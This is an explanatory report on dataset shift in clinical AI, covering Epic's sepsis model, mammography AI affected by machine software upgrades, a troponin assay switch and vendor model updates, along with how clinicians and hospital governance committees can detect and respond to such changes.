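# Clinician Reliance on AI and Dataset Shift: How Physicians Can Notice and Respond When a Model's Inputs Change

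## Clinical AI tools and the meaning of dataset shift

Clinical AI tools turn information about a patient into something a doctor or nurse can act on, such as a risk score, a mark on an X-ray or a draft note. Developers build most of them by fitting a statistical model to the records or images of past patients. The model can go wrong when new patients, or the way a hospital measures and records them, differ from those in the original data. Dataset shift is this mismatch between the data used to build a model and the data it now receives. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether clinicians are prepared to recognize it, since clinicians generally have to notice and report a malfunctioning tool.

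### From a patient's record to an alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health record software, sells a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) describe the second version in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Every 15 minutes, the model uses 66 items of information from a patient's record to compute a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital picks a decision threshold, and when a patient's score rises above it, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treating for sepsis.

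The model is a large collection of small decision trees. Each tree is a short chain of yes-or-no tests on the inputs, such as the hypothetical test "Is the heart rate above 110?" The results place the patient on one branch of each tree. Each branch has a number, and the program combines the numbers from all the trees into the score.

A program that reads mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer, works in much the same way, but its input is the brightness of millions of pixels. A neural network reduces the pixels to a single suspicion score. The network consists of layers of arithmetic, with weights that the developers adjusted until the output matched the known diagnoses of past images. If the score is above the threshold, the software outlines a region for the radiologist to check again. A lower threshold flags more cancers but also more healthy women. The sepsis alert involves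 the same trade-off, and the model cannot determine the right balance, because that depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

Tuttle and colleagues tested the sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays at three hospitals around Boston. The model ran in silent mode, meaning that clinicians did not see its output. Sepsis developed in 3.3% of the stays. Scaled down to 1,000 stays and rounded to whole patients, the results at a threshold of 25 look like this:

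| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| No alert | 13 | 847 | 860 |
| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags, 20 of 33 (62% before the counts were rounded). Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, 847 of 967, or 87.6%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, 20 of 140, or about one in seven, so a clinician who responds to every alert will respond to about six false ones for each true one.

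Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The tool would raise about 6 true alerts and 123 false ones, so fewer than one alert in twenty would be correct.

Two further measures concern the scores themselves and need no threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) measures ranking. Pick at random one patient who develops sepsis and one who does not; the AUC is the chance that the first has the higher score. A coin toss gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The Boston figure was 0.86, so the model put 86 of every 100 such pairs in the right order. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies: of 100 patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 10% risk, about 10 should turn out to have the disease. A model can rank well and still be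 badly calibrated. Halve every predicted risk and the order of the patients stays the same, so the AUC does not move, but every prediction is now wrong by a factor of two. (Epic's sepsis score is not a probability in the first place. A score of 25 does not mean that 25 such patients in 100 will develop sepsis.)

The model's measured accuracy also depends a good deal on how its predictions are counted. The figures above treat each hospital stay as one case. For patients with sepsis, they use the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. Tuttle and colleagues argue that this method overstates the model's accuracy. When they judged each prediction separately, the AUC fell to 0.62 and only 4% of alerts were correct. Judging each prediction is closer to what a nurse on the ward experiences. However, these results come from a preprint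 about one hospital network, which used the general version of the model without local adjustment.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied the same model at four American health systems that had each tuned it to their own past patients. Measured by hospital stay, AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and positive predictive values from 13% to 26%. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, the AUCs fell less than in Boston, to between 0.75 and 0.85, but only 3% to 5% of the predictions above the threshold were correct. The same score also meant different things at different hospitals. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 in Portland, 35 in Cleveland and 37 in Atlanta. If all four had set their thresholds to catch that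 share, a patient with a score of 30 would have triggered an alert in Michigan and Portland but not in Cleveland or Atlanta. Some of the spread in thresholds may come from the local tuning.

### What dataset shift is

Each of these measures describes a model used on a particular group of patients, in a hospital with particular machines and habits. If any of these change, the figures can change too, even if the software stays the same.

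The change can come from moving the model to another hospital or from the passage of time. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, define a "site" as a location in space and time, so the same hospital counts as a different site next year. Many researchers use "drift" for a gradual decline in performance in one place. Finlayson and colleagues reserve the term "dataset shift" for cases where the mismatch makes the system perform worse. A wider sense that covers any mismatch is more useful in practice, because a mismatch can exist for some time before it does harm, and occasionally it does none. Lasko and colleagues point out that a model may even perform better at a new hospital if more of the patients there are easy cases.

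Models are so exposed to dataset shift, they explain, because doctors care about the disease, but a model receives only recorded observations. These depend on the disease and also on who ordered the test, why, and which machine was used. The model estimates P(Y | O), the probability of a diagnosis Y given the observations O, so the hospital's habits affect its estimates through O. Nothing in the fitting procedure separates patterns of illness from patterns of hospital routine. If the sickest patients at one hospital get their chest X-rays on a portable machine, then traces of that machine in the image predict illness, and a powerful enough model will use them. Such information can be useful, and radiologists also want to know who ordered a film and what was happening to the patient at the time. But a pattern that depends on one hospital's routine may not hold where the routine is different.

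A model can perform poorly on new data for reasons other than dataset shift. An overfitted model, which has learned chance patterns in its development data, will fail even on new patients from the same hospital. Evaluations can also define the outcome differently. For the first version of Epic's sepsis model, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 from external studies, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 from the company's own work. Lasko and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop in one external evaluation to a more careful definition of sepsis in the test data, and Wong and colleagues suspect that using antibiotic orders as an input also contributed.

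Whatever its cause, a mismatch is not visible in the output. The trees in the sepsis model have a branch for every possible value, so a patient unlike anyone in the development data still gets a score between 0 and 100. Suppose the breast clinic buys a new X-ray machine whose images have slightly different contrast. The model applies the same arithmetic to the pixels as before and produces a suspicion score of the same form. A check of the file format would find nothing wrong. Counting the errors would expose the problem, but that requires the true diagnoses, and a missed breast cancer may not be discovered for years. A hospital can run separate software that compares today's inputs with last year's, but somebody has to install it and look at the results.

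### Leeds and Copenhagen

Doctors ran into this problem long before hospitals had electronic records. Lasko and colleagues go back to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease and it failed on data from elsewhere. The most striking early case came a decade later. In Leeds, in the north of England, Tim de Dombal and his team wrote a program, AAPHelp, to diagnose the cause of sudden abdominal pain. It applied Bayes' rule:

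P(disease | findings) ∝ P(disease) × P(findings | disease)

The first factor on the right is how common the disease is among such patients, and the second is how often patients with that disease have those findings. The program's probabilities came from Leeds patients.

De Dombal, Leaper and colleagues (1972) reported in *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* that their program was right in 91.8% of 304 cases where it was developed, while the most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 79.6%. In 1976 the group tried the program with colleagues at Bispebjerg Hospital in Copenhagen, and its accuracy fell to 65%.

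The program's probabilities were right for Leeds but wrong for Copenhagen. In *Mind the Gap*, a 2024 essay in the *New England Journal of Medicine* excerpted at length in the newsletter *A Country Doctor Reads*, Lea and Jones find nothing wrong with the program's hardware or software. Pancreatitis took different forms in the two cities, possibly because of different drinking habits, and people described their pain differently. The two hospitals also defined "acute abdomen" differently. The Copenhagen group included people with urinary stones or infected fallopian tubes, whom the Leeds data had left out. Lilford, who later worked with de Dombal, adds differences in age, sex and referral patterns in *A Fascinating and Perceptive Slant on ‘Big Data’, Machine Learning*.

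Lasko and colleagues recount that de Dombal himself came to doubt that such a program could be built from one hospital's data and work at others. The later record is mixed. A trial in several British hospitals in the 1980s found that the Leeds program improved diagnosis. But *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) reports that an abdominal-pain program tested on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals was right in only 48 to 59% of them, while the clinicians were right in 65%.

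### Three families of tools and how widely hospitals use them

The sepsis alert is a risk score based on health records. Such scores estimate the chance of an event such as sepsis, readmission or death. The mammography program is an image reader. Both produce a number that someone can compare with a threshold and later with a diagnosis, so the measures above apply to them directly.

Language-model assistants generate text, such as a summary of a patient's chart, an answer to a clinical question, or a visit note drafted from a recording of the conversation (which vendors call ambient documentation). They are harder to score because someone has to decide what counts as a correct summary before computing a sensitivity. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, note that the text can also vary between identical requests. According to Baydili,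 Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, fluent answers give little insight into where they came from or how well calibrated they are. The inputs to these assistants can still shift, for instance when a hospital changes its note templates or a new drug comes into use. The families of tools are also becoming less distinct as developers combine text, images and records in one system.

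All three are now common in US hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyzed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals and estimated that 81% used some form of AI in 2025. About 70% used it to predict risks for inpatients, 55% to help interpret medical images and 73% for ambient documentation. Hospitals that reported using a tool may have used it in only one ward or throughout the hospital. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of hospitals had text-generating tools built into their record systems in 2024. By the same measure, the share was 61% a year later. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from their record vendor and 68% had models from other companies, so the people who run a tool are often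 not the people who know its development data best.

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians used at least one AI application in their practice. The association's headline figure of 81% also counts physicians who were unsure what their practice offers. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. In November, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported on a later survey, which found that use had surged over the year and that many physicians now turn to AI when making clinical decisions.

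These tools are common, and their scores look the same whether or not the data still fit the model, so people have to detect dataset shift by other means. It is not obvious who is in a position to do this. Clinicians know their patients well but see them one at a time, while a data team sees thousands of scores but may never meet a patient. It is also unclear how months of mostly sound advice affect a doctor's readiness to doubt the next score. Someone who suspects a shift must then decide how to respond. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alert in April 2020, but when is that the right response, and when would it be better to move the threshold or keep the tool running while someone checks?

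## Kinds of dataset shift and documented cases

Whether a hospital should switch a tool off, move its threshold or leave it alone depends on what has changed. Statisticians sort dataset shifts by asking which probabilities differ between the old data and the new. Write x for the inputs, such as a patient's temperature and blood results or the pixels of a mammogram, and y for the disease, which a patient either has or does not have. Four quantities matter:

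- P(x) is how often each set of inputs turns up.
- P(y) is how common the disease is, its prevalence.
- P(x | y) is what the inputs look like among patients with the disease, and among patients without it.
- P(y | x) is how likely the disease is in a patient with those inputs. A risk model tries to estimate this one.

Multiplying them in pairs gives the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of inputs and disease occurs:

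P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses "data shift" for any change in this joint distribution between development and use. Definitions of narrower kinds of shift usually add an assumption about what has stayed the same. No factor changes alone, however. For example, if P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not, then P(y) or P(x | y) must also change.

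### Input, prevalence and concept shift

In input shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays fixed. Suppose a hospital that mostly treats young adults takes over a clinic for retired people. It now has many more 80-year-olds, but an 80-year-old with a given set of blood results is as likely to have sepsis as before. The overall sepsis rate will probably rise, because more of the patients are at high risk. A model with the correct P(y | x) at every age would still estimate risk correctly. The danger is for patients who were rare in the development data, because the model's estimates for them were never much better than guesses.

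In prevalence shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays fixed. During a winter outbreak, more of the people who come in coughing have pneumonia, but pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in summer. Here P(y | x) cannot stay fixed, since the same shadow on the film is now more likely to be pneumonia. Bayes' rule tells us by how much:

new odds of disease = old odds of disease × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

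When disease prevalence changes but P(x | y) does not, every patient's odds of disease are multiplied by the same factor, so the ranking of patients by risk stays the same. Sensitivity and specificity at a given threshold also stay the same because they depend only on P(x | y), but positive predictive value and calibration change.

In concept shift, P(y | x) changes in a way that prevalence alone cannot explain, so the same inputs now imply something different about the disease. The textbook version holds P(x) fixed, but it rarely stays fixed in a hospital. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2022) gives the arrival of COVID-19 as an example, since a model trained to recognize bacterial pneumonia then had to classify a different pneumonia. Concept shift can make the model's ranking of patients wrong, as well as its threshold.

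The boundary between input shift and concept shift depends partly on which inputs the model has. Huang and colleagues also describe a model that learned to predict death from COVID-19 before there were vaccines. It would badly overestimate the risk once most patients were vaccinated. They present this as a shift in the data, not in the concept. But if the model has no input for vaccination, then two patients with identical inputs, one from 2020 and one from 2022, have different risks of dying, which is concept shift. Add vaccination status to x, and P(y | x) may well stay fixed while P(x) changes. (The model would still need retraining, because it has never had data on a vaccinated patient.)

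### Technology, population and behaviour

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* groups dataset shifts by cause: changes in technology, changes in population and setting, and changes in behaviour. This grouping is practical because people on a ward notice new scanners and new kinds of patients, but can't observe P(y | x), the probability of an outcome given the model's inputs. The paper's supplement, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, gives cases for each group.

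One cited example of a change in technology is a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. Its accuracy dropped suddenly when the hospital changed its data management software, because the new program recorded identical measurements slightly differently. The example cited for a change in population and setting is a model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes whose AUC fell from 0.91 at a university hospital to 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital.

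The examples in the behaviour group are the easiest to misread. When the US agency that runs Medicare introduced new billing codes for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight, while the recorded death rate fell. Doctors and billing staff are far more likely to have started labelling milder cases as sepsis than sepsis is to have become more common, though the counts alone would suggest a prevalence shift. For a model that takes its y from billing codes, this is a concept shift, because a patient with the same inputs is now more likely to get the label.

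The cause of a shift suggests who will know about it, such as the engineer who installed the software or the billing department. A single cause can produce any of the three formal kinds of shift, and the kind suggests which repairs can work.

### Two shifts that produce the same complaint

A hypothetical clinic uses a tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% on 1,000 patients, 10% of whom have the disease. In one kind of shift, prevalence falls to 2% while the tool's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In another, a new scanner cuts specificity to 70% while prevalence and sensitivity stay the same.

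| Per 1,000 patients | Before | Prevalence falls to 2% | Scanner cuts specificity to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| True alerts | 80 | 16 | 80 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 | 270 |
| All alerts | 170 | 114 | 350 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 14% | 23% |

Before the change, about half the alerts were correct. Afterwards, most were false in both cases, and a clinician who followed them up would make the same complaint about too many false alarms. But the number of alerts differed. When the disease became rarer, the tool raised fewer alerts than before, with only eight more false ones. With the new scanner, it raised twice as many alerts and three times as many false ones.

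The remedies differ too. When the disease has become rarer, the tool itself isn't broken. If it reports probabilities, the hospital can correct them with the formula above. The prevalence odds have gone from 1 in 9 to 1 in 49, so a patient to whom the tool gives a 50% risk now has a risk of about 16%. The hospital could also raise the threshold, but it would be choosing to miss some of the 16 true cases in exchange for fewer false alarms. After the scanner change, correcting for prevalence would be a mistake, because the prevalence is still 10%. The hospital has to address the change in the images instead, for instance by setting a separate threshold for the new scanner or retraining the model.

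### Michigan's sepsis alert in April 2020

Real cases are harder to classify. The University of Michigan paused alerts from the first version of the Epic sepsis model between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported that the model was raising too many alerts. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked how well the alert counts supported the nurses' reports. They used data from four health systems, including Michigan's, and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

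Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 953 of the 10,159 patients in these hospitals triggered an alert on a given day, or 9%. Three weeks after it, 1,363 of 6,634 did, or 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Two weeks later, the share of patients triggering an alert had reached 23%.

The drop in patient numbers can explain part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts spread over 6,634 patients would come to 14%. But the drop cannot explain the 410 additional alerts a day. Those must have come from patients who scored higher than the usual intake, many of them presumably with COVID-19.

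*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, co-written by the chair of the hospital's AI governance committee, calls the additional alerts spurious and attributes them to a changed relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be a concept shift. But Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and later data from other hospitals raise the possibility that some of the alerts were correct. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) studied five Massachusetts hospitals from March 2020 to November 2022. Of the admissions with a positive coronavirus test, 28.2% involved sepsis associated with the virus. In the first months, a third of the patients with this sepsis died.

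The classification therefore depends on what y stands for. If it stands for any life-threatening reaction to infection, many of the April alerts may have been right, and Michigan was seeing a sudden rise in very sick people. But many of the same alerts were false if y means bacterial sepsis, which is what antibiotics treat. The case for the pause holds under either definition, because hospitals had built their sepsis routines around bacterial infection, and an alert that starts the wrong routine is little help even when the patient is in danger. The pause was also temporary. Wong and colleagues, who studied both versions of the model in 2026, report that Michigan was using the original version for live alerts before it switched to the second.

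### A software upgrade in Scotland

In the Grampian region of Scotland, four of the X-ray machines used for breast screening received a software upgrade, while the women being screened stayed much the same, unlike the patients in the Michigan case. Researchers in Aberdeen later ran a commercial AI reader on 55,916 screening examinations from 2016 to 2019 to study its recall rate, the share of women it would call back for further tests.

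The vendor's preset threshold would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled. Nobody had evaluated the AI on this model of machine, so the researchers had the vendor set a local threshold. They plotted the recall rate by month and saw it jump on all four machines, on different dates. The AI had not changed, but metadata in the image files showed that each jump coincided with the machine's move from software version 1.7 to 1.8.

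The AI's monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% before the upgrade and between 24% and 39% after it. There was no similar jump for the radiologists and other staff who had read the same images first, whose monthly rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes the upgrade as a change in sharpness that was hardly visible to the human eye. It gives the rise in recalls as about fourfold, whereas the Aberdeen researchers' own estimate is threefold. With a separate threshold for each software version, the AI's recall rate fell to 13.0%, and it still flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found.

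Because the study was retrospective, no woman was recalled unnecessarily, and no clinician could have noticed anything at the time. If the AI had been in use, the radiologists would probably have noticed the additional recalls, but they would not have found the cause by examining the mammograms more closely.

Upgrades to mammography software are routine. Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings of 498 British mammography systems between January 2023 and February 2024. They found seven models, with between two and seven versions of the workstation software in use for each. One screening centre used image processing that carried the centre's name and appeared to be custom-made. The audit did not test AI on the images, so it shows how much the inputs vary but not how often the variation causes harm.

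### A threshold from 2016 in London

Researchers at Google and several British hospitals encountered the same problem in live use, and they had planned for it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes how they connected Google's mammography AI to two NHS screening services with 12 sites across London. The system ran on 9,266 examinations between November 2023 and February 2024, but its results did not affect patients' care. The team had used historical data, mostly from 2016, to choose the threshold for each service.

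After about two weeks the team compared recall rates. At one service the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women, against 3.8% for the first human reader. At the other the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%. The team had aimed for a gap of no more than two percentage points, so it raised the thresholds. In the following weeks only one service met that target, with an AI rate of 6.7%, exactly two points above the first reader. At the other the AI's rate was still 10.0%, against 4.7% for the first reader.

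Kelly and colleagues suspect several causes, which together cover all three practical groups. The services had bought newer machines. In the team's earlier study of past mammograms, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. The mix of cases also differed. Finally, the human readers were recalling fewer healthy women than in 2016. This last change does not affect the AI's scores, but it widens the gap between the AI and the readers it was compared with.

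The AUC stayed at 0.98 throughout, the same as in the older data. This figure should be treated with some caution because the London data contained only 73 cancers, all of them found by human readers, since women flagged only by the AI had no further tests. Still, a high AUC is compatible with a bad threshold, because AUC measures only how well the model ranks cases.

Suppose four healthy women score 10, 20, 30 and 40, and a woman with cancer scores 70. With a threshold of 35, the tool recalls two women, one of whom has cancer. A new machine then adds 20 points to every score. The healthy women now score 30, 40, 50 and 60, the woman with cancer scores 90, and the tool recalls four women. The woman with cancer still has the highest score, so the AUC is 1 both times. If the threshold is raised to 55, the tool recalls the same two women as before.

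This works well only if all the scores shift together. Suppose half the women go to the new machine and half to the old one. A healthy woman who scores 60 on the new machine might outrank a woman with cancer who scores 55 on the old one. The ranking of the whole group gets a little worse, and no single threshold suits both machines. The Scottish service had this problem while only some of its machines had the upgrade, so it needed a separate threshold for each software version. A hospital that monitors only its overall AUC could miss the problem in either situation.

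### A model that was weak from the start

Epic's original sepsis model performed poorly in several external validations, but dataset shift may not be the reason. Andrew Wong and colleagues published one of these studies in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021, when hundreds of hospitals had already installed the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the original as a regression model with static coefficients, so every hospital got the same weights.

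To test whether dataset shift explains the sepsis model's poor results in outside studies, researchers could in principle score it on new patients from the sites where it was developed, using those studies' definition of sepsis. If it does badly there too, no shift has occurred, and the model never had the accuracy its developers reported. Outsiders cannot easily run this test on a commercial product, but a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues comes close. They ran both versions of the model on the same patients in four health systems. The original had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct. The second version did better at every site and every threshold.

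Both versions were tested on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis, so unfamiliar patients cannot fully explain the original's weak performance. They may explain part of it, because each hospital had tuned the second version, but not the original, to its own records. The original also used antibiotic orders as an input, which would inflate its results in the company's tests because a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already.

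A model that ranks patients poorly raises many false alerts even in an ordinary month, so the pandemic was probably not the only cause of the problems at Michigan in April 2020. The false alerts due to poor ranking would have continued after the patient population returned to normal. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the original version of the model in August 2025.

### A new troponin test

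Troponin is a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged, and emergency departments measure it to decide whether a patient with chest pain may be having a heart attack. In October 2021, three Scottish hospitals switched from testing for one form of the protein, troponin I, to testing for another, troponin T. They continued to classify patients as low-risk if their level was below 5 nanograms per litre.

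Li, Boeddinghaus and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of switching high-sensitivity cardiac troponin assays on risk stratification*, compared 25,849 patients from the year before the switch and the year after it. The share of patients whom a fixed rule classified as low-risk fell from 57.3% to 17.6%, and the share who went home after a single blood test fell from 47% to 30%. The patients still classified as low-risk were younger (median age 41, down from 52), and only 0.2% of them had a heart attack, were hospitalized for heart failure or died of heart disease within a year, compared with 0.8% before. The rule was not an AI model, but any model with an input called "troponin" would have received the same altered numbers.

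If x is just the number in the record, this is concept shift, because a result below 5 now implies a lower risk than it used to. If x also includes the name of the test, P(y | x) can stay fixed while only P(x) changes. The patients' hearts are the same under either definition of x. But a new test can also change y, the outcome, because doctors use troponin to define heart muscle injury. Li and colleagues had found in earlier work that the hospitals identified more such injuries after the switch.

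Some changes of this kind have little effect on a model's output. Subasri and colleagues built a model that predicts hospital deaths in Toronto from 91 inputs. Two of the hospitals upgraded to a more sensitive troponin test in 2015, and the researchers' statistical test for shift detected nothing. It did detect a shift at another hospital when doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests, one for heart failure and one for clots. The researchers ran the statistical test on the model's predictions, so it could detect a new troponin test only if those predictions changed. They may hardly have changed, because the model had 90 other inputs, unlike the Scottish rule, which used only one number.

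### A vendor update

The data can also stay the same while the model changes. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of a commercial mammography AI, Transpara 1.7 and 2.1, on the same 117,709 examinations from Norway's screening programme. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means a high risk of cancer.

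The newer version was better overall. Its AUC for cancers found at screening was 0.976, up from 0.949, and it gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of these cancers, up from 87.1%. But some cancers scored lower than before. Among the 737 cancers found at screening, 58 rose to a score of 10 and 11 dropped below it. Among the 200 cancers found between screening rounds, 23 rose to 10 and 24 dropped below it. The newer version also gave a 10 to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had recalled needlessly, up from 25.2%, so its scores would have supported more of the radiologists' false alarms.

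By the definitions above, this is not dataset shift, because x and y are identical in both runs. It might well look like dataset shift to a radiologist, because the scores behave differently from last month and rules of thumb such as "an 8 is usually nothing" may no longer hold. Checking the inputs would reveal no change, so the hospital needs to know the version number and the date of the update.

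Epic changed its sepsis model more drastically, replacing the regression model with decision trees but keeping the score range of 0 to 100. Wong, Cao and colleagues counted alerts from the original model at a threshold of 6, while the second version caught 60% of sepsis cases at thresholds of 14 or more. A hospital that left its threshold at 6 after the update would be applying it to scores on a different scale.

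### Language-model assistants

A language-model assistant has no clear original P(x) to compare with today's charts. Developers train the underlying model on an enormous amount of general text, not on the records of a defined group of patients, and hospitals often cannot find out what that text contained. The assistant also has no single y. If it summarizes charts, it has to get medicines, allergies, diagnoses and dates right, and it can fail at one of these while doing well at the others.

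A hospital can get around this by making its own baseline. Suppose its staff check the assistant's summaries of 200 charts and count how many leave out a medicine the patient takes. Those charts can then stand in for the development data, with the chart as x and the patient's medicines as y, so the three kinds of shift apply again. A new note template that puts the medicines in a different place is an input shift. An increase in the number of patients taking a certain drug is a prevalence shift. Concept shift occurs when the same words come to mean something else. Finlayson and colleagues give an example from psychiatry that applies to any software that works on clinical notes. The 2013 revision of the American diagnostic manual merged Asperger syndrome and related conditions into a single autism spectrum disorder.

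The vendor may also replace the underlying model, which would be an update like the one in Norway rather than a shift in the data. And because identical requests can produce different text, as Fosset and colleagues noted, the staff would have to run each chart several times to learn how much the summaries vary when nothing has changed. Without a baseline, staff can still catch individual wrong summaries but cannot tell whether errors are becoming more common.

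## What clinicians can notice for themselves

Clinicians who use a tool every day will sometimes catch it making a mistake, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the tool has always made that kind of mistake or the data have shifted. The 2021 letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* argues that recognizing a shift takes both vigilant clinicians and sound technical oversight by an AI governance committee, the hospital group that approves, monitors, changes and withdraws AI tools.

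Under this scheme, clinicians should note when the model's predictions differ from their own judgement, and they should often ask themselves whether anything about their practice is unusual or has recently changed. The committee monitors the model and makes it easy for clinicians to report concerns.

### The 2021 checklist

Most of the letter is a table of 14 questions, sorted into the three groups of causes described earlier. For each question it lists tasks for the committee, tasks for frontline clinicians and possible remedies. Here is one question from each group:

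| Type of change | Question | Frontline clinicians | Governance committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Do new devices supply the model's data? | Report changes in how staff acquire the data | Compare the hospital's devices with those the model expects, and keep track of replacements |
| Population and setting | Is the hospital using the model in a new practice setting? | Report outputs that seem less sensible there | Consider running the model in silent mode first |
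| Behaviour | Has clinical practice changed? | Report subtle changes in practice | Ask departments about major changes, and use automated monitoring |

A model that looked for hip fractures on X-rays shows how a new device can cause problems. According to Finlayson and colleagues, its only input was the image, but it had learned to detect the scanner's brand and model and the date of the order, and it depended heavily on them. The model did much worse when researchers compared patients who were alike in these respects. Replacing the scanner could therefore make such a model fail immediately. A doctor would probably know about the new scanner but not that the model depended on the old one.

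A model may be less accurate in a new setting. CC-Cruiser, a Chinese program that diagnoses cataracts in children, was more than 98% accurate in a pilot study but less than 89% accurate in a trial at several hospitals.

In one study of hospital records, the time at which a doctor ordered a blood test was more useful for prediction than the result for up to 86% of the tests. Doctors usually order a test because something worries them. If a hospital adds the test to an order set, a bundle that doctors order for everyone with a certain complaint, the order no longer means that anyone was worried. A model that treats the order as a warning sign will then give these patients scores that are too high.

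All of this is expert advice. The letter has no data on whether clinicians who follow the checklist catch more shifts than those who don't.

### Causes and symptoms

The tasks for frontline clinicians involve two kinds of evidence. A clinician may know of a cause, such as a new scanner, blood test, order set, record template or group of patients. Or they may see a symptom in the tool's output, such as more alerts than usual, repeated disagreement with their own judgement, or odd scores in one group of patients. By this division, eight of the 14 entries ask clinicians to report possible causes, four ask for symptoms and one asks for both. (The last asks them to understand the tool's intended use and watch for their own biases.)

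A clinician who knows what causes a shift can act before the tool gives bad advice. The Scottish hospitals that changed their troponin test had to plan the switch, so staff could have asked beforehand whether the old cut-off would still work. Sometimes clinicians can remove the cause. Finlayson and colleagues describe a commercial program for detecting melanoma whose specificity differed by up to 40% depending on whether someone had drawn on the skin with a surgical marker. A dermatologist who knows this can photograph the mole first and mark it afterwards.

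Symptoms of dataset shift usually appear too late to prevent wrong outputs from affecting care, because they show up in the tool's output on real patients. By the time a nurse notices that there are too many alerts, colleagues may have acted on some of them. Symptoms can appear early enough if a hospital runs the tool in silent mode and sees them before any clinician sees a score, or if a doctor dismisses the first wrong score because it is absurd.

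But clinicians can know about a change without knowing whether it matters. Toronto's switch to a more sensitive troponin test had no detectable effect on the mortality model's predictions there. Clinicians also can't report changes they never hear about, like the mammography upgrade in Scotland. Even when they know about a gradual change, there may be no obvious time to report it. In England, a heart disease risk model became badly calibrated over several years, most likely because more and more people were taking statins, which doctors already knew about.

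Hospitals have had similar trouble with older alerts that follow hand-written rules. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists changes in clinical recommendations, workflow, software releases and hospital policy among the contributors to malfunctions. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* quotes a 2016 analysis which found that such malfunctions were widespread and that hospitals' testing, monitoring and feedback systems were inadequate to catch them before they reached users. So clinicians will often be the first to see a symptom, whether or not anyone has told them the cause.

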